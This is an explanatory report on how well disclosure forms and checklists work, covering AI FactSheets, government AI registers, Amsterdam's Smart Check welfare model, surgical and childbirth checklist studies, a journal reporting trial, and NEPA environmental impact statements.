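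## What do organisations disclose when they fill in forms about their AI?

New York's law specifies exactly what auditors must calculate. Most other forms about AI contain open questions that organisations answer in their own words. Organisations usually explain what a system is for, but write little about the data behind it or how well it works. Governments that want fuller answers from vendors also leave gaps when they report on their own systems.

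### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025, including some that aren't public. The form has 23 questions, each with an empty text box. Two of the researchers scored the answers on four topics, from 1 for little or no relevant information to 3 for substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

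Vendors did best at describing what their product is for, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. They did worse on training data, where 22 sheets got the lowest score. They disclosed performance about as poorly, with 21 sheets reporting no results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so a city could not use the figures to compare two products.

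The table shows some typical answers and what a buyer would still need to ask.

| Topic | What a vendor wrote | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "tens of thousands of images" | What the images show and where they came from |
| Performance | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Which questions the vendor used and who judged the answers |
| Poor operating conditions | Results "totally depend on the use case" | Which uses go badly |
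| Bias | "a mandatory human review process" | Who does the reviewing and what they look for |

A low score reflects the vendor's answer, not its product, so a vendor may have tested its system thoroughly and still score low because it wrote nothing about the testing. A buyer who has only the sheet can't tell that vendor from one that did no testing.

### Why the answers read like advertising

The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs". When asked about performance, another said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which doesn't show how often the reports are wrong. Some buyers wanted this kind of answer. A finance specialist at one city told the researchers that what mattered was how a product solved the problem, not how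 it worked.

Vendors also had reasons to leave out technical detail. They assumed that anything they gave a public agency could reach a competitor through a public records request, and small firms without lawyers were especially cautious. Others didn't have the information. A company that builds a chatbot on GPT-4, for example, can't describe the data OpenAI used to train the model.

In practice, vendors have to submit a FactSheet to join the Coalition or sell to its members, but the Coalition's reviewers mainly check that every question has been answered. In the cost model described earlier, this puts q, the chance that a check exposes a hollow answer, close to zero.

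### Why agencies kept using it

Officials and vendors nevertheless valued the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation. If a vendor writes vaguely that humans review the output for bias, an official can follow up by asking how many cases each reviewer sees in an hour. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect answers but "felt safe in the relationship", and Kuehnert and colleagues report that the exchange let them keep improving the system together.

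That is the study's best evidence that a FactSheet changed anything, and it comes from one person's account. The researchers didn't follow purchases, so nobody knows how often a FactSheet has led a city to reject a product or rewrite a contract. A conversation also requires an official who knows what to ask, and many local governments don't have one. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the Coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits and trial runs.

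The sample probably makes disclosure look better than it is. Everyone in it had chosen to work with a group that promotes disclosure. The researchers volunteered in the Coalition and recruited partly through existing contacts. Hundreds of vendors reportedly use the form, so the 39 sheets may differ from those sent straight to buyers. The scoring system was not designed for the FactSheet, and another team might have distinguished a 1 from a 2 differently.

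### How fully governments report on themselves

Many governments don't keep a list of the AI they use, though they might be expected to disclose more than vendors because they are under less competitive pressure. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three required agencies to report their uses to a central repository. Ten others had a voluntary one.

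#### Canada

Canadian departments are supposed to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for every system that the federal directive covers. When Canada's since-abandoned AI bill was still before Parliament, researchers writing in The Conversation counted 18 published assessments. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments should be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)". Without a count of the systems that need an assessment, we can't tell whether 18 was most of them or very few.

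In November 2025 the government also launched a public register of its AI systems, covering more than 400 systems across 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still need an impact assessment, because software that only officials see may be used to sort visa applications. A public chatbot may not need one if it doesn't decide anything.

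We therefore can't tell from the register how many assessments are missing. It also has no fields for risks, legal basis, outside evaluation or appeals, information a person would need to challenge a decision. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability".

The impact assessments are more useful to the people affected, at least in immigration. Nearly half of the published assessments are in that field, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the assessments as the main public source of information for William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, about the systems that help decide his clients' cases.

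#### The United Kingdom

UK practice is better documented. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools, and the government publishes the completed records online. It began as a voluntary scheme in 2021. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, and the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December.

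Early official reviews found low compliance. Computer Weekly reported that there were seven records in March 2024, and that only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found 33 records and complained in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that too few departments were reporting, according to The Stack.

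Publication then sped up. The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, counted more than 70 records in May 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government met its own deadline of December 2025 to publish records for every tool in scope that departments had identified by March 2025. No department faced a penalty for missing records, so criticism from Parliament, a public deadline and help with the paperwork can apparently be enough to get forms completed.

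But the government measured its success against a list that departments drew up themselves, as in the example of the invented city that completed all 20 of its 20 forms. The target also left out arm's-length bodies, the public organisations that deliver services at some distance from ministers.

Das and Guha looked for tools missing from the ATRS by comparing it with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government AI projects. The collection contained 135 British systems and the ATRS contained 133, but the researchers could confirm only six matches. Of the collection's 65 Norwegian systems, 48 also appeared in Norway's national register. The 129 unmatched British systems may include local projects and pilots that the UK rule doesn't cover, and some may appear in the ATRS under another name, so the result doesn't prove that departments hid them. Someone would have to check which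 of the 129 belonged in the register.

Nobody outside the organisation checks whether a record is true, either. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, describe a tool to help police in Hampshire and the Thames Valley grade the risk of domestic abuse. The police published a detailed record in 2022, with 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or changed the record. The tool was on hold, so the police may not have broken their promise, but readers could learn about the hold only from other sources.

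In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. These effects are separate from whether completing a record leads a department to improve or abandon a tool, and an inaccurate record could also increase trust.

#### The United States

American federal agencies publish a much larger inventory, with 3,611 entries by Das and Guha's count. It has fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information they looked for, and it is the only register in the study with a field for appeals. But on average, agencies filled in only 54.9% of the fields, the lowest figure for any country. They often left the appeals field empty, which could mean that the question didn't apply, that people have no way to appeal, or that nobody got round to answering. British departments left almost nothing blank. A form with more fields can score lower on this measure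 even if it produces more information.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found similar problems earlier. In December 2023 it reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

In April 2025, the White House budget office added duties for "high-impact" uses of AI in memorandum M-25-21. These are uses in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal, and had to stop any use that didn't comply. Unlike the inventory, these rules can, on paper, stop an agency from using a system. However, each agency decides which of its uses are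 high-impact, much as New York employers judge how heavily they rely on a tool, and its own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

#### Does compulsion help?

Making disclosure compulsory doesn't reliably produce longer registers or useful content. The voluntary Dutch register has 1,507 entries, more than ten times as many as the compulsory British one, though the two cover different kinds of organisation. Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but researchers found that many were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

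China attaches the strongest consequences to registration, although its rules apply to companies. A company can't legally launch a public-facing AI service without a registration number, and some app stores ask for the number before they list an app. Pi and colleagues report that the Chinese register had 5,822 entries by November 2025. Companies must give regulators detailed security assessments, but the public sees only basic information such as the developer's name and the algorithm's purpose. These rules get companies to submit the forms, but outsiders can't observe how carefully regulators check them.

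### What happens when software fills in the form

Commercial software already does part of this work. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares ten products for managing AI compliance, with published prices from $799 to about $29,500 a month. Most keep a list of a company's AI systems and assess their risks. Some give the user a separate questionnaire for each law, so they still rely on a person's answers. Others scan code or technical records. The results are harder to embellish than a person's answers, but scanning works only once the system exists.

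Yang and colleagues built PASTA, a tool that uses a language model to check a description of an AI system for conflicts with five laws and proposed laws, including the EU's AI Act. PASTA takes less than two minutes and costs about $3 to run. Its severity scores for violations had a correlation of 0.63 with those of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking. This makes it accurate enough to help a small team find problems, but not to replace a lawyer.

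A person still has to write the description. The 12 practitioners who tried PASTA took 28 minutes on average, and they said the effort was valuable because it made them reflect on their system's design. If a language model wrote the description too, the team would save about half an hour but lose that reflection, which may be most of the value of a form that serves mainly as a reminder.

PASTA also assesses a system from its description. Like the compliance checkers that help companies classify their systems, it can't verify whether a confident statement about data quality is true.

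Nobody seems to have measured whether language models make completed forms less informative, but there is good reason to expect it. A detailed answer is evidence of real work only if it is easier to write for someone who did the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 vendors have tested their products properly. If 40 of those vendors and 10 of the others write a detailed answer about testing, a buyer who reads one can be 80% confident that the vendor did the tests. If every vendor then has a language model, and 48 of the vendors that tested and 45 of the others write detailed answers, the buyer's confidence falls to 48/93, or 52%, which is close to the 50% the buyer would assume without reading an answer.

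The loss would be smaller for questions whose answers a buyer can check, such as requests for the test data or a previous customer's phone number. The FactSheets were already full of generic answers, so there may be little information left to lose on questions about training data.

Language models could also help. An agency that leaves half its inventory blank may have the missing information in its files but nobody to copy it over, which a model could do at low cost. An official without technical training could use a model to find what a vendor's answer leaves out. Whether forms get better or worse probably depends on whether readers ask for evidence as well as written answers.

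### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam, one of the first cities to publish an algorithm register, did far more than fill in a form. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications to check more closely for errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the project.

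The system, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics of each applicant and deliberately left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its results. The city also tested for bias and consulted experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, but the city continued.

Tests on past cases showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch. The developers changed the weight given to different cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the gap. But when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than human caseworkers at finding the right applications to investigate. The city dropped Smart Check that November.

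The project failed to produce a fair fraud detector, but the procedure was not box-ticking as defined here, because it changed the decision. A city that had stopped after the tests on past cases would have had an impressive file, with expert advice, a consultation and a corrected model, and would have put a biased system into use. The live trial exposed the problem, which mattered only because the city was willing to act on a bad result. Dutch politicians had good reason to act after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Another government might have explained the same result away.

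It is less clear that the city needed to run the trial. If it had listened to the council, it would have ended the project without trying a flawed model on real applicants. But the council might also have opposed a good system, and the trial gave the city evidence about how this one performed. Ending the project also left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and they may have biases of their own.

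## Do checklists work in surgery and in scientific publishing?

Researchers have tested checklists in much the same way as Amsterdam's live trial, by counting deaths and complications after surgery and by scoring scientific papers. The results suggest that a checklist can help a surgical team that has learned to use it, though probably by less than the first large study reported. Requiring people to report that they completed a checklist achieves much less.

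### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe three points at which the team stops to confirm its 19 items aloud:

- Before anaesthesia, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, what the operation is and where on the body it will be. They also check for consent, allergies, breathing risks, likely blood loss and a working oxygen monitor.
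- Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role and confirms the patient and the operation. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what could go wrong. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
- Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the name of the operation, that no needles or sponges are missing, and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

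The strongest argument for the checklist is that it is cheap and catches mistakes in time to correct them. Supporters also think the conversation it prompts matters more than the items on it. In the PSNet interview *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a patient-safety researcher, recalls that in his 25 years as a surgeon he thought avoiding an operation on the wrong side of the body was the surgeon's job alone. He sees the checklist as a way to make everyone in the room feel responsible.

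### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada, in 2007 and 2008. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist within a few years. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced a checklist. They found no statistically significant fall in deaths or complications.

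The table gives both sets of results. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome became less common, and the 95% confidence interval shows which values are reasonably compatible with the data. Haynes and colleagues didn't publish confidence intervals, so the odds ratios and intervals for the eight hospitals are rough calculations from their published rates.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
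| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% (0.66% to 0.76%) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% (0.60% to 0.70%) |
| Odds ratio for death | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.82) | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% (3.76% to 3.96%) |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% (3.71% to 3.92%) |
| Odds ratio for complications | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

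### Why the results differ

The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped to develop the checklist, responded in *When checklists work and when they don't* (2014) that the Ontario study was too small. It covered more than 200,000 operations, but few of those patients were likely to die, and about a fifth had eye surgery. If checklists cut deaths by 10%, from 0.71% to 0.64%, researchers would need roughly 210,000 operations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, about twice as many as the Ontario study had.

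Urbach and colleagues are right that their study was large enough to detect a halving of deaths, and it found no reduction close to that size. But it can't rule out a reduction of up to a fifth. The two studies' confidence intervals for deaths overlap slightly, at odds ratios of about 0.80 to 0.82. Gawande also cites a programme at 74 American veterans' hospitals that combined the checklist with a day of team training and reduced deaths by 18%. A reduction of that size would be consistent with all three studies, although it would be near the edge of the Ontario study's interval.

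Gawande also objects that Ontario measured results too soon and never observed whether teams were using the checklist. The figures showing at least 98% compliance after June 2010 came from the hospitals themselves. Gawande describes the implementation as weak, with no team training or local adaptation. That is a little unfair, since 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used an educational programme or other special measures, and nine had customised the checklist. But the province didn't require formal team training, and nobody knows how good the hospitals' programmes were. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early got no better results than those that adopted it late, as with the diversity programmes described earlier.

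Critics of the original study also have a strong case. Urbach and colleagues argue in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that the checklist's items could not halve deaths even in combination, and that many of them were already standard practice in North America. At one of the eight hospitals in the original study, 94% of patients received all six of the safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked, both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain this, but the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried out the briefings. The staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study.

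The explanation is more obvious at another of the eight hospitals, where the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96% and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A checklist can apparently help a lot where staff often omit a treatment that works.

The two sides debated again in the BMJ in 2019, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, with David Urbach and Justin Dimick against Alex Haynes and Gawande. Urbach and Dimick objected to studies that single out the patients or hospitals that used the checklist fully. In one Dutch hospital, for example, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed every item, but rose by 57% among those whose teams didn't use the checklist at all. Teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so much of this difference probably isn't due to the checklist.

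The same objection applies to South Carolina's results. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but deaths across the state did not fall detectably. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may simply identify hospitals that were able to improve, but reply that even those hospitals need a tool to do so.

By then, researchers had published only one randomised trial of the surgical checklist, which covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths. Its analysis also left out patients in the checklist group whose teams hadn't used the checklist, which reintroduces the selection bias that randomisation is meant to prevent.

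Systematic reviews can't settle the dispute when so many of the underlying studies have these weaknesses. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) reviewed 25 studies and found that checklists did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. One of those studies, which covered 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries. *Safety of surgery* (2024) assessed the quality of meta-analyses of the WHO checklist but found only three to include.

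The most favourable recent evidence comes from Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the checklist.

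Supporters would reply that a checklist is only supposed to work as part of a larger effort. Their favourite example is a programme to prevent catheter infections in intensive-care units in Michigan, where the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, although this is also a before-and-after comparison. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* notes that the checklist was just one component of the programme. According to Leape, each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and staff spent five months on training and data collection before the programme began.

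### What the record says and what the team did

Ontario's completion figures are less convincing because records at other hospitals have been inaccurate. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video of 45 operations in one Danish operating room, where a nurse ticks off the items on a computer.

| | Medical record | Video |
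|---|---|---|
| Items completed, all three pauses | 89% | 47% |
| Items completed before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Operations with any final pause | 93% | 80% |

The pause before the first cut typically lasted about 40 seconds, and across the three pauses an average of 76% of the people present stopped what they were doing. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so an anaesthetist's silent check of the oxygen monitor did not count. The true gap in safety checks is probably smaller than the table suggests. But the checklist is meant to make the team talk, and the record was badly wrong about whether they did. The study also covered only one room in 2021, and the staff knew the cameras were on and may have behaved better than usual.

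Other observers have also found that surgical teams often don't complete the checklists their hospitals adopt. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist. Almost all the British hospitals Gawande cites reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but completed the final pause in fewer than half.

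Some hospitals do better. In research published by AHRQ (2024), the US government's healthcare research agency, teams completed at least 80% of the items in about half of the operations observed, and performance was related to teamwork and the surgeon's support. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital let staff adapt the checklist and standardised how they carried it out. It also clarified what it expected of them, because it had assumed that surgeons would run the checklist but had never specified their role.

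These are practice gaps, in the terms used earlier. A nurse may tick every box without meaning to deceive anyone, because the software prompts for a tick and the patient is already asleep. But a health ministry that receives only the ticks can't tell whether a team talked.

### Better care at birth, but no fewer deaths

The BetterBirth trial in India avoided most of the weaknesses of the surgical studies. It tested a WHO childbirth checklist of 28 practices, such as washing hands, measuring blood pressure and giving a drug to prevent severe bleeding. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial. The researchers matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. Coaches visited these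 facilities an average of 42 times. The researchers enrolled 157,689 women and followed up almost all of them.

| | Checklist and coaching | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that observers saw staff carry out, month 2 | 73% | 42% |
| The same, month 12 | 62% | 44% |
| Births followed by death or serious harm within seven days | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The last row combines stillbirths, deaths of mothers and newborns, and serious complications in mothers. The relative risk was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). The programme clearly changed what staff did but had no detectable effect on harm to mothers and babies, so this is an outcome gap rather than box-ticking. Gawande was one of the researchers, so bias against the checklist is unlikely to explain the result.

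Semrau and colleagues don't conclude that the practices are useless, because separate evidence supports each one. They think staff may not have improved enough, or the facilities may have lacked skills and medicines that the programme didn't supply. For example, staff measured blood pressure more often but didn't give more magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Hand hygiene reached only 35%. Too little coaching alone can't explain the result either. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) found that more frequent coaching led to better adherence but not to better health.

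The trial also shows how quickly staff can stop using a checklist. Staff used the checklist on admission in 57% of observed births at month 2, but in 17% at month 12, four months after the coaching ended.

### A journal asks for a checklist and doesn't read it

Scientific journals use checklists to make authors report how they did their research. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper on animal experiments should include, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting barely improved.

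*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring a completed checklist improves compliance. The trial, known as IICARus, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015 into two groups. The journal required authors in one group to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page where the manuscript dealt with each item. It handled the other group as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

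The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained reviewers, who didn't know which group a manuscript belonged to, scored each one on the 38 parts of the guidelines, and a third resolved disagreements. The main outcome was the share of manuscripts that complied with all 38, which was zero in both groups.

A paper that meets 37 of the 38 parts still fails the test of full compliance, but the checklist made little difference on more forgiving measures either. The typical manuscript complied with 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. Only one part improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% to 74%. An author can easily add the type of food or the hours of light after an experiment is over. The share of manuscripts that reported whether researchers assessed the results without knowing which animals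 had received the treatment stayed at about 19%.

There were hints of other improvements. The share of manuscripts that stated whether the animals had been randomised rose from 29% to 42%, but Hair and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it for statistical significance. The checklist also delayed manuscripts, which spent a median of nine days in the journal's office instead of six.

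Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. If an author ignored two requests for a checklist, the manuscript still went ahead, and 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group had none. The trial therefore tested only the effect of asking for a checklist, and can't show what would have happened if editors had read it. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) suggests they might have found mismatches. Only three of the papers it examined included a checklist, and the answers didn't match the papers.

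Ten Nature journals were firmer and required authors to complete a different checklist when they first revised a paper. Hair and colleagues found that reporting quality at these journals improved significantly compared with other journals. Authors at that stage are close to publication and have a strong reason to satisfy the editor. But this evidence is weaker than the PLOS ONE trial because the policy wasn't randomly assigned. The Nature journals may have made other changes at the same time, or their authors may already have been improving faster. The checklists also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the two results to enforcement. The result does fit earlier research cited by Hair and colleagues, in which checking papers against the guidelines during peer review improved reporting.

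### Reminders for a team and forms for an outsider

A surgical team uses its checklist while it can still act on the answers. If nobody has given the antibiotics, someone can give them before the surgeon cuts. The PLOS ONE authors received their checklist after the experiment had finished, when they could improve only the description. The surgical pause also helps the patient even if nobody records it, whereas the journal's form helps mostly when someone reads it.

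Ontario used the surgical checklist as both a reminder for teams and a reporting tool by asking hospitals to report how often teams used it. This was reasonable because a ministry can't watch every operation, but it gave hospitals an incentive to keep reported use high whether or not teams were talking to each other.

Most accountability tools for algorithmic systems resemble PLOS ONE's form. The GovAI Coalition checks FactSheets about as lightly as the journal checked its forms, and buyers have no published paper to compare the answers with. If reporting barely improved when the form and the evidence were in the same submission, we should expect even less from a FactSheet when nobody asks follow-up questions.

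Canada's impact assessment could work more like a surgical checklist, because departments have to start it during design, when they can still change the system. The fairness checklists that researchers have designed with AI teams could too. But a Canadian official can complete the questionnaire alone, without the conversation that Leape thinks is the point. In a closer copy, the developers, a caseworker and someone from the legal department would meet just before launch, say aloud what could go wrong, and have the power to delay the launch. Nobody has tested whether this would work for algorithms, and BetterBirth is a reason for caution.

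Surgical teams may also gain less from doing the work properly than was assumed in the cost model. Leape points out that their incentive is mostly moral, since a pilot's mistake also endangers the pilot, while a surgeon's mistake harms the patient almost entirely. A developer is even further removed from the people affected and may never meet anyone the system rejects.

Researchers in Ontario counted deaths across more than 200,000 operations and still couldn't tell whether surgical checklists had a modest benefit or none. A city that wants to know whether a form reduces wrongful benefit refusals will usually have far fewer cases, so it would do better to start by checking whether staff do what the form says. Møller and colleagues did this for surgery with 45 operations in one room.

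## Did impact assessments change decisions in environmental and privacy regulation?

Canada's algorithmic assessment and its European counterpart are modeled on the older studies that agencies write about a project's effects on the environment or privacy. These studies are supposed to come early enough to change the project, unlike the PLOS ONE checklist, which authors received after their experiments had finished. They have sometimes changed projects, mostly when a court, outside critics or a determined official could challenge a poor study. Nobody knows how often this happens, and since 2025 the United States has weakened the outside review that seems to have given environmental studies much of their influence.

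### What the environmental law requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, makes American federal agencies study the environmental effects of what they plan to build, fund or permit. In practice, an agency works through a flowchart:

1. If the project belongs to a category that the agency has already decided is normally harmless, such as routine maintenance, it gets a "categorical exclusion" and needs little or no further study.
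2. If no exclusion applies and the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment. This ends either with a "finding of no significant impact" or with a decision to do the full study.
3. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. It has to cover the expected effects, the harm that the agency can't avoid, and the alternatives. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them in the final version.

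The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates this work, has estimated that about 95% of reviews end with an exclusion and fewer than 1% lead to a full statement. An agency classifies its own projects, so it can influence the result much as the provider of an AI system can. It can also avoid the full statement honestly, by redesigning a project until its effects are no longer significant. The law professor Bradley Karkkainen pointed out in 2002 that agencies often do this and that it may improve many projects, but that they rarely check afterwards whether the promised measures worked.

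Even a full statement doesn't oblige the agency to protect the environment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a proposed ski resort in Washington State. In its study, the Forest Service recommended a permit for 16 lifts and 8,200 skiers. The state's wildlife agency warned that a herd of more than 30,000 deer could shrink by over half. The Forest Service thought the loss might be 15%, but it reported the state's view too.

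An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to develop measures to reduce the harm before issuing the permit. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency has to discuss such measures in reasonable detail but doesn't have to adopt them. After a proper study, the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth losing the entire herd, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

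The Court also wrote that the procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". If that is wrong, an agency can comply fully with NEPA while only ticking boxes.

### Did the statements change projects?

Early on, many agencies resisted NEPA, and in 1973 the law professor Joseph Sax predicted that statutes like it would produce little except law-review articles and contracts for environmental consultants. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that many people inside and outside government had come to think that NEPA had made agencies take the environment seriously.

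Agency employees credited oversight that Congress hadn't planned. The statute put nobody in charge of enforcing it, but judges began to halt projects with inadequate impact statements, which led to delays, expense and bad publicity for agencies. The Council on Environmental Quality also issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines.

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), which includes case studies of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, the political scientist Serge Taylor explained how impact statements could affect decisions inside an agency. Agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write the statements. These analysts had little power over the engineers who ran the projects, but they could warn that a judge might stop a project if the statement ignored its damage. The warning carried weight because environmental groups might sue. Those groups couldn't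 watch the agency plan, so they relied on the analysts' published findings to challenge it. Taylor concluded that an environmental unit's influence depended on its own commitment and independence, its outside support and the clarity of its goals.

This is a convincing account of how a statement can change a project, but we can't estimate how often this happened from case studies and employees' opinions. NEPA also applied to every federal agency at once, so there are no exempt agencies for comparison. Congress passed several stricter environmental laws in the same decade, which could account for much of the improvement.

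Researchers have had more success checking the forecasts. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared 239 forecasts in 29 American impact statements with what happened. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to the outcome, and many were too vague to test. Agencies have a reason to write vaguely, because nobody can prove a vague forecast wrong. Vendors get the same protection when they write on a FactSheet that performance "depends on the use case".

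### Long documents and weaker courts

Lawsuits also encourage padding. A judge may reject a statement that leaves out a topic but is unlikely to reject one for an unnecessary appendix, so a cautious agency adds the appendix. Final statements published between 2013 and 2018 averaged more than 600 pages, which few residents or senior officials will read. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have made agencies both think harder and produce more paperwork. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them.

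The Supreme Court went further in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The environmental statement ran to about 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it paid too little attention to the drilling and refining the railway would encourage elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and in how much detail. It called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and it blamed earlier rulings for making agencies write ever longer statements. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), it is unclear whether the Court clarified the old standard or invented a new one.

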